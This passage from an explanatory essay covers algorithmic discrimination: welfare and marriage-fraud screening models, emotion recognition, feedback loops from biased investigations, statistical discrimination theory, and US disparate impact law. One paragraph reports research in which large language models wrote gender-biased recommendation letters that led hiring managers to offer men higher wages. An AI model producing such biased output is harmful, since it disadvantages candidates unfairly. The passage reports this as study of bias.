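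The tribunal accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination" but dismissed the appeal, because people who knew the criteria could adapt their behaviour to them. It also reasoned that the outcome for a couple depends on the investigation, since the model is only used to select who gets investigated. That is true, but an investigation is itself a burden. Public Law Project's legal director calls such investigations "invasive and unpleasant" in the charity's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*. The charity later challenged the algorithm itself, and the Home Office declined to discuss the specifics of that challenge with the BBC.

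### Feelings read from faces

Emotion recognition software uses facial movements in a camera image as features to predict a person's emotion, on the assumption that angry people scowl and happy people smile. A registrar who notes a couple's "unusual" behaviour is similarly guessing at their feelings from how they look.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the research on the assumption that facial movements reveal emotions. People do scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but how they show anger, fear or happiness varies substantially between cultures, between situations, and between individuals in the same situation. The same movements can also express different emotions. Someone who scowls during an interview may be angry, or may be concentrating on a difficult question.

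Other evidence suggests that cultures have a good deal in common. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. The links between particular expressions and settings, such as weddings or sports, were about 70% the same across twelve world regions. But the network had learned to name expressions from English-speaking raters in India, so it used their categories. The study also could not check what anyone felt, because it compared faces only with settings.

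The EU's AI Act relies on this variation to justify a ban. Recital 44 cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, because expressions "vary considerably across cultures and situations, and even within a single individual". Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The scientific concern would apply equally in shops and at borders, where the Act generally permits these systems but treats them as high-risk. The ban is narrower because of the recital's other argument, that workers and pupils are in a weak position to refuse.

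### Do confirmed cases vindicate the features?

People usually defend features like distance or an age gap by saying that they work. After the first reports about DUO, the Dutch politician Joost Eerdmans pointed out that three quarters of the students who went to court had lost, and asked sarcastically whether the system was really the problem (Erasmus Magazine's *SP calls for DUO checks to be paused* (2023)). Udbetaling Danmark tested Model Abroad by checking whether strong foreign ties went together with fraud in cases it had already investigated. The Home Office built its model from the results of past referrals.

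An agency with limited staff ought to look where the fraud is. But confirmed cases come only from investigations, and the agencies often used the same features, or the hunches behind them, to decide whom to investigate.

A hypothetical town has 1,000 students who live near their parents and 1,000 who live far away. In each group, 100 are cheating, so distance does not predict cheating. The inspectors believe it does, and they make 300 visits to the first group and 100 to the second. They choose students at random within each group and never make a mistake.

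| | Near parents | Far from parents |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Students who cheat | 100 | 100 |
| Visits | 300 | 100 |
| Confirmed cases | 30 | 10 |
| Confirmed cases per 100 students | 3 | 1 |
| Confirmed cases per 100 visits | 10 | 10 |

Three quarters of the confirmed cheats live near their parents. A model trained on all 2,000 students, with "confirmed cheat" as the label, will associate living nearby with triple the risk. If the agency trusts the model and makes all 400 visits to nearby students the next year, it will find about 40 cheats, all living near their parents. The feature will look like a perfect predictor, although the students' behavior hasn't changed. All the accused could lose in court, because they did cheat. Eerdmans's figure, even if it is right, covers only people DUO accused, so it can't show how many students living far from home cheated but were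 never visited.

The last row of the table reveals the error, since inspectors find as many cheats per visit in one group as in the other. An agency can avoid this error by training its model only on people it has investigated, as Rotterdam did, as long as the investigations are fair.

Suppose inspectors expect students who live near home to be cheating, and take a half-empty wardrobe as proof. They visit 300 of these students, 270 of them honest, and wrongly find against 30 of the honest ones, which brings their confirmed cases to 60 (20%). They give students who live far from home the benefit of the doubt, wrongly find against none, and confirm 10 cases in 100 visits (10%). Living near home then appears to double the risk even per visit, and testing on further cases from the same inspectors will show the same pattern. Binns described this problem to the tribunal, using the example of officials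 who believe that a ten-year age gap is suspicious and therefore investigate such couples more rigorously.

The rules for deciding cases can make the problem worse. The Home Office's *Suitability sham marriage or civil partnership* sets the standard of proof at the balance of probabilities, meaning that a sham must be more likely than not. An official who already sees an age gap as a bad sign will need less further evidence to reach that standard. In Denmark, according to Udbetaling Danmark's guidelines, there are "no fixed boundaries" between being single and cohabiting. A former head of citizens' services told Amnesty about a divorced couple who lived on different floors of the same building, shared an old car and ate together twice a week, while their three children moved between the two floors. His staff argued over whether this was one household, and whichever answer they recorded would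 have reflected their idea of a family.

Confirmed cases can make a useless feature look useful or hide a useful one, depending on how the agency chose whom to visit. For example, if inspectors visited distant students only after a tip-off, and half the tip-offs were right, they would confirm 50 cases in 100 visits, and living far away would look like the greater risk.

In 2023, 54% of the cases that Danish investigators opened with Really Single turned out to be legitimate. The other 46% had something wrong, which may be far better than chance, but we can't tell how much the model adds without knowing the rate among single claimants picked at random. Another Danish model, which looks for invented jobs in maternity benefit claims, was trained on only about 30 known cases. If caseworkers found those 30 by looking at a certain kind of family business, the model will keep flagging businesses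 of that kind.

An agency could break the loop by making some visits at random and judging them by the same standard in every group. It would have to keep the results and the score each person had at the time. Udbetaling Danmark overwrites its high-risk list, which would prevent this.

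## Statistical discrimination: using group averages to judge individuals

An inspector who suspects a student of fraud because he lives near his parents is judging him by what she believes about a group. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*. A decision-maker can't observe what matters about a person, so she relies partly on the average of the person's group, or on how informative that group's test scores usually are. She doesn't have to dislike the group, whereas in "taste-based" discrimination an employer gives up some profit to avoid hiring people he dislikes. Most of the research is about employers, but the same mathematics applies to a model that scores applicants.

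### The signal model

Edmund Phelps published the basic model in 1972, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated and criticised it. Let q be a worker's ability. The employer sees only a signal y, such as a test score:

y = q + noise.

If ability and noise both follow bell curves and are unrelated, the best estimate of q for a member of a group with average ability m is

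estimate = c·y + (1 − c)·m, where c = var(q) / (var(q) + var(noise)).

The weight c is the test's reliability. If the test is perfect, c is 1 and the group average has no effect, while if the test is useless, c is 0 and each person's estimate is their group's average.

Suppose ability has a mean of 50 and a variance of 100 in both group A and group B. The noise has a variance of 25 in A and 100 in B, so c is 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B.

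| Test score | Estimated ability in A | Estimated ability in B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 66 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 34 | 40 |

The employer trusts the test less for members of B, so a high score raises their estimated output less and a low score lowers it less. The average estimate is 50 in both groups, so if employers pay people their estimated output, the groups earn the same on average. Aigner and Cain therefore denied that this version of the model explained the pay gap between black and white Americans.

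Most employers, though, hire only from the top. If a firm wants an estimate of at least 60, a candidate from A needs a score of 62.5 and a candidate from B needs 70. The firm hires 13% of A and 8% of B. Among people whose true ability is 65, it hires 69% of those from A and 31% of those from B. Raise the bar to 70 and it hires 1.3% of A and 0.2% of B. In their survey *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, Fang and Moro (2010) describe a proof by Cornell and Welch that as the number of candidates per job grows, the chance that the group with better signals takes every job approaches certainty. (A firm that hired nearly everyone would favour B, because low scores count for less there.)

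Phelps also considered groups that differ in average ability. If B's mean is 40 and c is 0.8 for everyone, a score of 70 gives an estimate of 66 in A and 64 in B. If the test is noisier and c is 0.5, the gap grows to five points. An able member of B is rated below a member of A with the same score because B's average is lower.

### What a culturally loaded test does to the signal

A culturally loaded test can produce a noise gap like the one between A and B. For example, an interview might score candidates on how well they talk about their achievements. In A, every family teaches children to do this. In B, half the families teach it and half teach their children not to boast. This difference in upbringing raises or lowers a B candidate's score by about 8.7 points, whatever their ability. That adds 75 (8.7 squared) to the ordinary noise variance of 25, for a total of 100. The average score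 in B is still 50, so an employer who compared only the two averages would miss the extra noise.

Fang and Moro note that language barriers between employers and minorities could have the same effect. Aigner and Cain cited research from the early 1970s that found the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white students.

Suppose the interview also takes ten points off everyone in B, so a candidate who would have scored 70 scores 60. Aigner and Cain considered this kind of bias inconsequential, because an employer who knows about it can add the ten points back and still estimate her ability at 60. An employer who doesn't know about it, but correctly believes that B's average ability is 50, estimates 55. If he instead works out B's average from the interview scores, he gets 40 and estimates her ability at 50, ten points lower than he would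 have without the bias. Records of how people from B perform at work could expose the mistake, unless the supervisors who write those records also confuse confidence with ability.

A test that measures one group less accurately than another can, over time, make equally talented groups unequal in ability. Ten extra points of ability raise the estimate of a worker's ability by an average of eight points in A but only five in B, where the test is noisier. In Lundberg and Startz's 1983 model, as summarised by Fang and Moro, people in B therefore invest less in their skills.

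### Beliefs that make themselves true

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1973 that two groups could become unequal even if they began identical and the test used to judge them worked equally well for both. Coate and Loury turned the idea into a full model in 1993. An invented example with round numbers can illustrate it.

Suppose a firm has good jobs that pay workers an extra $12,000. It gains as much from a trained worker in such a job as it loses from an untrained one, so it wants anyone who is more likely than not to be trained. The firm can't observe training, so it uses a test. Trained workers pass a quarter of the time, untrained workers fail three quarters of the time, and all other results are unclear. Groups A and B each have 1,000 workers. In each group, 200 can get trained for less than $3,000, 500 for between $3,000 and $9,000, and 300 for more than $9,000.

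Suppose the firm expects most people in A to be trained, and gives them the job when their results are unclear. A trained worker then always gets the job, and an untrained one gets it a quarter of the time. Training is therefore worth three quarters of $12,000, or $9,000, so 700 people train. Of the 600 people with unclear results, 525 are trained, so the firm was right to give them the job.

Suppose the firm expects few people in B to be trained, and insists on a clear pass. Training then raises a person's chance of getting the job only from zero to a quarter, which is worth $3,000, so 200 people train. Of the 350 people with unclear results, 150 are trained, and the firm was right to turn all 350 down.

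The firm's beliefs about both groups turn out to be correct, even though the groups differed at the start only in what the firm believed about them. In A, 775 people get good jobs, compared with only 50 in B. The firm also loses, because it fills fewer good jobs with trained workers. Fang and Moro point out that workers and firms in this model would both prefer the outcome with more training. But a small employer that relaxed its rule for B would lose money on people with unclear results and barely change anyone's incentive to train.

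A model trained on these firms' records would learn that 70% of A and 20% of B have training, and its predictions would remain accurate on new data. The test also satisfies measurement invariance, because trained people have the same chance of each result in both groups. An auditor who looked for cultural loading or label bias would find none, even though the model would be treating a social arrangement as a fact about the people in B.

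Economists disagree about how hard it is to escape such an arrangement. In Coate and Loury's model, group A loses nothing if group B catches up. In a later model by Moro and Norman, wages depend on how many people do each kind of work, so more training in one group reduces the reward for training in the other, and the groups' interests conflict. A temporary hiring quota might move everyone to the better outcome, but according to Fang and Moro, inequality usually remains possible in these models even when firms meet the quota.

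### Mistaken beliefs

Phelps and Arrow both assume that employers are right about group averages. Aigner and Cain defended this assumption by arguing that an employer who wrongly thought one group more productive would overpay its members and lose business to competitors with better judgement.

Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, answer that employers often get too little feedback to correct themselves. A firm that rarely hires from B collects little evidence about B, and hiring more people just to learn about them costs money. In their review of discrimination research in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018, 61.9% of papers distinguished prejudice from statistical discrimination, but fewer than 7% allowed for mistaken beliefs in their analysis.

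The researchers also ran an experiment in which some participants answered a set of questions and others, acting as employers, offered them wages based on profiles that included age, sex and country. The employers offered Americans less than Indians, and women less than men. Americans and Indians had done equally well, so a standard analysis would have concluded that the employers disliked Americans. But when the researchers asked the employers what they expected, they said Americans would do much worse. Women had done worse than men, by more than the wage offers implied. The employers then learned the true averages and made offers to ten more workers, and their offers moved in the direction those averages implied. They would have had little reason to change their offers if their stated beliefs had only been a cover for dislike.

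### Ban the box

Many American job applications used to include a box to tick if the applicant had a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws make employers wait until later in the hiring process to ask. Campaigners hoped this would help black men in particular, since they are more likely to have convictions.

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested the effect by sending about 15,000 fictitious online applications for entry-level jobs in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect in 2015. The applicants were all young men with distinctly black or distinctly white names, and the researchers randomly varied whether each had a conviction.

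Employers who asked about convictions called back 8.2% of applicants who had one and 13.4% of those who didn't, so the campaigners were right that a record is a serious obstacle. But removing the box widened the racial gap. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* reports that companies that had to remove it called back 10.7% of black applicants before the law and 10.4% afterwards. The rate for white applicants was 0.8 percentage points higher before the law and 4.4 points higher afterwards. In relative terms, the white advantage grew from 7% to 43%.

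An earlier draft, Agan and Starr (2016), breaks down who gained and who lost. Callbacks also rose by 1.3 points at companies the law didn't affect, so the last column subtracts that general rise.

| Applicant | Callbacks before | Callbacks after | Change beyond the general rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, with a conviction | 8.8% | 15% | +4.9 points |
| White, no conviction | 13.8% | 15% | −0.1 points |
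| Black, with a conviction | 8.4% | 11% | +1.3 points |
| Black, no conviction | 12.7% | 11% | −3.0 points |

In the signal model, an applicant's answer to the criminal-record question is a signal with very little noise. When employers can't see it, c, the weight on individual information, falls towards zero and they rely on the group average instead. Black men with clean records could no longer prove they had them, while white men with convictions benefited from being judged by their group's average.

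The employers also seem to have got the averages wrong. In a national survey of young men without college degrees that Agan and Starr analysed, 29.4% of black men and 24.7% of white men had a conviction. The difference was much larger between men with a GED, a certificate people can earn instead of finishing high school, and men with an ordinary diploma, at 43% and 18% respectively. An employer judging applicants by these conviction rates would have avoided those with a GED, but removing the box didn't significantly change how employers treated them.

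The experiment measured callbacks, and the evidence on actual jobs is weaker. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, concluded that the laws led to statistical discrimination against minority men. A Census Bureau working paper, *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025), corrected errors in Doleac and Hansen's coding of the laws. After the corrections, their result held in one national survey, but another no longer showed a detectable effect on employment.

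*Racial Profiling in Hiring*, from the National Employment Law Project, objects that such studies blame the policy instead of the racism it exposes. That is a fair complaint about responsibility, but it doesn't help the men who stopped getting callbacks.

Adding a signal can have the opposite effect. Agan and Starr cite Autor and Scarborough's study of a retail chain that introduced a personality test. Black applicants scored lower on the test, but black hiring didn't fall. Autor and Scarborough took this as a sign that managers had already been assuming black applicants would score lower.

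Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications to job advertisements for new graduates. Their model predicts more discrimination where hiring depends on subjective judgement instead of facts an employer can verify. In management jobs, black men and women, white women and Hispanic men received 28% to 43% fewer callbacks than otherwise identical white men. The signal model would predict something similar where good information is scarce, but vague criteria also leave more room for prejudice, so this pattern can't distinguish statistical discrimination from prejudice.

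### Signals that carry earlier discrimination

An employer who treats identical CVs the same can still pass on discrimination by others. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) distinguish *direct* discrimination, different treatment of people with the same signals, from *systemic* discrimination, which arises because decisions elsewhere gave equally qualified people different signals. Together they make up *total* discrimination.

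The researchers sent applications with distinctly white or black names to car-industry firms. Among applicants with no work experience, the callback rate was 13 percentage points higher for those with white names. One previous job raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 10 points, and the racial gap among applicants who had one was 4 points. A study of only experienced applicants could understate discrimination, because fewer black applicants would have got the first job. Using the number of local vacancies and a survey of how often callbacks lead to jobs, Bohren, Hull and Imas estimated that about half of the total discrimination in the second round came from the first.

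The size of such an estimate depends on who counts as equally qualified. An earlier version of the paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), gives an imaginary example in which a nurse records patients' histories and a doctor uses the file to recommend cancer screening. One economist compares patients with identical files and finds that the doctor slightly favours black patients. Another compares patients who gave the nurse the same history and finds a slight advantage for white patients, because the nurse describes white patients' histories in more serious terms. A third compares patients who have cancer and finds a large advantage for white patients, because black patients less often know their family's medical history. All three are right about the comparison they made. Deciding which comparison matters is partly a judgement about who should answer for the nurse's wording or for a family's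 lack of access to doctors, and economists can't make that judgement from the data.

### The efficiency defence

Economists sometimes call statistical discrimination "efficient" because it makes the best use of limited information. If the firm in the first example applied one formula to both A and B, it would use a c of about 0.62. Its estimates would be worse for both groups, with the average squared error rising from 20 to 24 for members of A and from 50 to 53 for members of B. Aigner and Cain add that if B really is less productive on average, paying its members the same as members of A with equal scores would discriminate against A.

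This is a sound argument about prediction when the averages are correct and fixed. The employers in the ban-the-box experiment probably had the averages wrong. In Coate and Loury's model, the averages are correct but can change, and the employer's efficient response leaves both the firm and the workers worse off than they could be.

Employers can also improve the signal. Aigner and Cain expected that a large pay gap due to unreliable tests would create a market for better ones, which they compared to tests that employers give foreign workers in the workers' own language. An employer who keeps the poor test saves the cost of replacing it, while able members of B bear much of the cost of its errors.

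Even if every average were right and no better test existed, one could still object that equally able people are treated differently because of their group. At an ability of 65, a candidate from A was more than twice as likely to get the job as an equally able candidate from B. Aigner and Cain accept that equally able people may get different pay, but call this economic discrimination between groups only if it affects the groups' average pay. A rejected candidate has little reason to accept that definition. US employment law doesn't use it either, and forbids hiring decisions based on racial generalisations even when they are accurate.

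Some economists doubt that the theory describes much real behaviour. In *Statistical Discrimination and the Distribution of Wages*, Bharadwaj, Deb and Renou (2024) worked out which wage patterns statistical discrimination could produce and compared them with American data. They interpreted the mismatch as evidence of taste-based discrimination against black workers. According to Quartz, William Spriggs, an economist who served in the US Department of Labor, considered the concept itself an example of racism in economics because it implies that bigoted beliefs could come from observing real differences. The model makes it easy to assume that employers' beliefs have a factual basis, so studies that measure those beliefs are especially useful.

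### Models that never see the group

Developers often leave race or sex out of a model's features to try to stop it from using group averages, but the model may still infer the group from other features. Even if it can't, the effect of leaving the group out depends on what is wrong with the test.

In another example, groups A and B have equal numbers and equal ability, and the developer's labels are perfect records of past workers' ability. The model fits either a separate line for each group or a single line for everyone, and the firm hires people whose estimated ability is at least 60.

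| Fault in the test | Does the model see the group? | Hired from A | Hired from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier for B | Yes | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Noisier for B | No | 7.3% | 12.5% |
| Noisier for B and ten points too low | Yes | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Noisier for B and ten points too low | No | 10.9% | 4.7% |

If the test's only fault is that its scores are noisier for group B, hiding the group from the model shifts the advantage to B. High scores are more common in B because luck plays a larger part in them, and the model can't discount them without knowing the group. If the test also scores B ten points too low, the model can't correct for that either, and B does worse than if the model had seen the group.

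Employers' expectations can also affect a blind model's decisions by changing whether people train. If few people in B train because training rarely benefits them, their applications will show fewer certificates and less experience. The model will then reject them based on accurate predictions that they are less qualified.

People are no better than models at correcting bias they can't trace to its source, and they may struggle even when they can. Bohren, Hull and Imas randomly assigned workers to two groups, then inflated one group's performance scores and deflated the other's. Some participants wrote assessments based on the scores, and others judged the workers from the assessments alone. When nobody knew who was in which group, the bias affected both the assessments and the later judgments. When the researchers revealed the groups and explained the bias, participants who saw the scores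 corrected part of it, but those who saw only the assessments made no statistically significant correction.

AI systems can introduce bias at the earlier stage too. In another experiment, Bohren, Hull and Imas had large language models write recommendation letters for identical fictitious CVs with male or female names. When each candidate had a letter written for their own gender, hiring managers assigned men a wage 21% higher than women. When both had the letters written for men, the difference shrank and was no longer significant. A screening model could therefore pick up bias from the letters even if it never saw the candidates' names.

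## Disparate impact law: when a neutral test must be justified

An employer whose hiring model never sees an applicant's race can often use that fact to defend against a claim of *disparate treatment*, which in US law means intentional discrimination because of a protected trait such as race or sex. The same defence fails against a claim of *disparate impact*, which means unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral practice, because the person suing doesn't have to prove intent. People rarely build culturally loaded proxies on purpose, so disparate impact is the part of the law most likely to cover them.

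Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal statute on job discrimination. In 1971, the Supreme Court interpreted it to cover disparate impact, and in 1991 Congress added the procedure for proving disparate impact to the statute.

### The three steps

Suppose a firm uses a written test to hire warehouse clerks. It hires 48 of the 80 applicants from group A and 12 of the 40 from group B.

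The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. Regulators use a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under this *four-fifths rule*, they generally treat a group's hiring rate as evidence of a disparity if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The firm hired 60% of A and 30% of B, so B's rate was only 50% of A's. To pass, the firm would have had to hire at least 20 people from B.

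The rule is crude, as two other sets of invented figures show.

| Hired from A | Hired from B | Ratio | How often chance alone would produce so large a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 80 | 12 of 40 | 0.50 | Less than 1% of the time |
| 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.50 | 37% of the time |
| 980 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.92 | Almost never |

The small firm fails the rule, perhaps through bad luck. The large one passes, although it rejects applicants from B five times as often as other applicants. The guidelines therefore let regulators also consider sample size and statistical significance. But these statistics can't show whether the test measures ability to do the job. The imaginary gaze program also had a ratio of 0.5, although the two communities were equally honest. A sound test could produce the same ratio if one community were less honest than the other.

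The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The guidelines ask for a validation study and recognise three kinds, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel summarises in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). A criterion study shows that scores predict or correlate with important parts of the work. A content study shows that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait, such as patience, that matters for doing the job well.

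Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. Suppose the firm could instead give applicants a trial shift packing real orders, which costs the same as the written test and predicts performance equally well. If the trial shift selected 42 people from A and 18 from B, the firm would still get its 60 clerks, but the ratio would rise to 0.86.

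Whether an alternative is equally effective depends on the practice's purpose. The experiment by Obermeyer and colleagues illustrates this, although Title VII doesn't cover hospital care programmes. The model trained on chronic conditions selected more black patients than the one trained on total costs, but it is an equally effective alternative only if the hospital aims to help the sickest patients rather than the most expensive ones.

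### Diplomas, supervisors' ratings and housing credits

*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) began at a power station in North Carolina, where the company had kept black workers in its labour department. The best-paid job there paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma for the better departments. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests. It set the pass marks near the median for American high school graduates, so roughly half of those graduates would have failed.

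The Supreme Court cited 1960 census figures showing that 34% of white men and 12% of black men in North Carolina had finished high school, a black-to-white ratio of 0.35. For the two tests, it cited another case in which 58% of white candidates and 6% of black candidates passed a battery that included them, a ratio of 0.10. Neither ratio describes Duke Power's own applicants.

White employees who had joined before 1955 without a diploma were still doing their jobs well and winning promotions. Duke Power had never studied whether either requirement predicted performance. It had only expected them to improve the general quality of its workforce. The Court unanimously ruled against the company, holding that a test "must measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". The diploma was also culturally loaded. The Court noted that North Carolina had long sent black children to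 inferior segregated schools. A missing diploma was therefore weaker evidence of low ability in a black man than in a white one.

*Griggs* gave employers a reason to produce validation studies, and the Court examined one closely in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). Shortly before trial, a paper mill hired a psychologist to compare workers' test scores with their job performance. Supervisors judged performance by comparing workers in pairs and picking the one who did the better job. The Court objected that nobody could know what criteria the supervisors used, or whether they all used the same ones. It also objected that the study covered experienced white workers, while the mill used the tests on newcomers, many of whom weren't white.

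Supervisors' ratings are labels, like the recruiters' verdicts in the imaginary hiring system, so *Albemarle* is an early warning about label bias. A vendor whose model predicts such ratings can easily produce a criterion study, even if the supervisors just preferred people who talked like them.

*Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) concerned federal tax credits for developers of cheap housing. Texas approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed homes for non-elderly tenants in areas that were less than 10% white, and for 37.4% in areas that were at least 90% white. A Dallas charity argued that this kept black families out of white suburbs. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, partly because they can expose unconscious prejudice and disguised hostility. But it also required "robust causality",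 meaning that a plaintiff must trace the gap to a specific policy. The charity couldn't do so, and the trial judge dismissed its case in 2016.

That requirement could be hard to meet for anyone challenging a model with hundreds of features, since the gap may not come from any single feature. In employment cases, Title VII allows a court to treat a decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its parts can't be separated for analysis. The plaintiff could then challenge the whole model without identifying which feature caused the gap.

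### Risk scores in Canada and electricity meters in Bulgaria

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada heard a challenge from Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man who had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons. The prison service had assessed him with five tools that estimate psychopathy or the risk of violent and sexual reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert argued that nobody knew whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The service had known of this concern since 2000 but had not investigated it.

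The prisoner won under a statute that requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. Seven of the nine judges held that the service had broken this duty by continuing to rely on the tools without checking them for what they called cross-cultural variance. This comes close to requiring a test of measurement invariance. It also makes the party with the data responsible for the testing, whereas an American plaintiff must begin by proving a disparity. The Court didn't find that the tools overstated the prisoner's risk, and his constitutional claims failed for lack of such evidence. The two dissenting judges read the statute more narrowly, as a duty to keep accurate records. The majority only declared that the service had broken the law and didn't order it to stop using the tools.

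EU law on indirect discrimination, discussed earlier in the case of the Dutch students, adds a comparison of a practice's benefits and burdens. In the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, the electricity company CHEZ mounted customers' meters about 1.7 metres above the ground, except in a mainly Roma district, where it put them on poles six or seven metres high. CHEZ said people there tampered with meters and stole power. Anelia Nikolova, who kept a shop in the district and wasn't Roma, complained that she couldn't read her meter.

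CHEZ was using a district as a proxy for theft. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that Nikolova could sue although she didn't belong to the group the practice stigmatised. It told the Bulgarian court to consider whether the company had acted on ethnic stereotypes, since CHEZ had called the tampering common knowledge instead of producing evidence for it. If the practice was neutral, CHEZ would still have to show that it needed the high meters and that no milder measure would work. Even a proxy that did predict theft could fail. The Court added that the practice could be excessive even if it was necessary, because it treated the whole district as suspects and kept honest customers from checking their bills.

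### The federal retreat

The US federal government has largely stopped enforcing the doctrine. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) describes it as telling agencies not to enforce bans on practices whose discriminatory effects are often unintended. A Justice Department press release quotes the order's claim that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. The EEOC, the Justice Department and the Energy Department withdrew guidance later that year, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

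On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel provided the legal argument for going further when it told the EEOC that its guidelines were unconstitutional. The next day the Transportation Department announced that its civil rights rules would cover only intentional discrimination. On July 23 the Education Department did the same for schools, where regulators had applied the doctrine mostly to suspensions and other discipline. Its rule took effect at once, without the usual public comment. In May, fair housing groups had sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau over changes to its lending rules.

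The EEOC has been dismantling its own framework in stages. On June 30 it rescinded guidance on voluntary affirmative action. Its plans for the coming year included repealing the Uniform Guidelines, though National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes the plans as a statement of intent and not a change in the law. In October it voted to rescind 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026). It has sent its proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. The government's personnel office has already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules, effective July 31, but federal agencies must still use job-related tests, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform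 Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* explains.

Another proposal would end a rule, in place since 1966, that companies with at least 100 employees report their workforce by race, sex and type of job every year. The EEOC voted 2–1 on July 21 to propose the change, according to Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. Those reports count employees, not applicants, so they can't supply the selection rates for a four-fifths calculation. The guidelines separately require employers to keep records on applicants. The White House's regulatory office renewed that requirement until June 2029, two weeks after the Justice Department called the guidelines unconstitutional, according to DirectEmployers (2026).

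### Counting by race, or checking the test

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that almost every job requirement affects some group more than others, so an employer is always at risk of a lawsuit. In its view, the easiest protection is to equalize results across groups, which means choosing people partly by race.

Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, used exams to choose which firefighters to promote. On the lieutenant exam, 58.1% of white candidates passed, compared with 31.6% of black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The city threw out the results, saying it feared a disparate impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well then sued. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against them because of race. The pass rates alone didn't justify the city's decision, because it had no strong evidence that the exams were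 unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally good alternative.

To defenders of the doctrine, this case shows that an employer with a job-related exam need not fear liability for a disparity, so New Haven had no need to discard the results. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the city discarded them anyway, as employers do when they might be sued. The exam also wasn't a pure measure of merit. Its written part counted for 60% of the score because of a union contract, as Justice Ginsburg pointed out in dissent, and not because anyone had found that this weighting matched what makes a good fire officer.

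The Office of Legal Counsel would remove the pressure by using disparities only to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. Employers would only have to show that a practice was a reasonable way to pursue a valid aim. Background checks, aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements would be "presumptively job-related", and only requirements with no plausible link to the job could be unlawful. Plaintiffs would need firmer proof that the practice caused the disparity, and any alternative they proposed would have to match the employer's practice on cost as well as results.

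That list of acceptable requirements includes both that the Court struck down in *Griggs*. Duke Power's explanation that they would improve the workforce in general might well satisfy the new standard. The Office of Legal Counsel distinguishes *Griggs* by pointing to signs of discriminatory intent, such as the company's segregated jobs and the date it introduced the tests. Those signs existed, but the lower courts had found no such intent, and the Supreme Court still ruled for the workers.

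Former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, published a rebuttal on July 1, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, a phrase about effects. They add that the Justice Department produced no evidence that the doctrine pushes employers into race-based decisions, and that the department relies heavily on an opinion in *Ricci* that only Justice Antonin Scalia signed. In their view, the law only requires employers to show that their tests measure ability to do the job.

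The pressure probably grows with the cost of answering that question. The guidelines list 34 essential documentation items for a criterion study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. A small firm that can't afford this might prefer to adjust its hiring figures quietly. That is a reason to make validation cheaper, but it doesn't show that plausibility is an adequate substitute. Many people believe that liars look away, so a court that asked only whether a link between gaze and honesty was plausible would accept the imaginary interview program. Local assumptions seem plausible to the people who share them, so a plausibility standard is weakest where cultural loading is most likely.

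### What remains, and *Mobley v. Workday*

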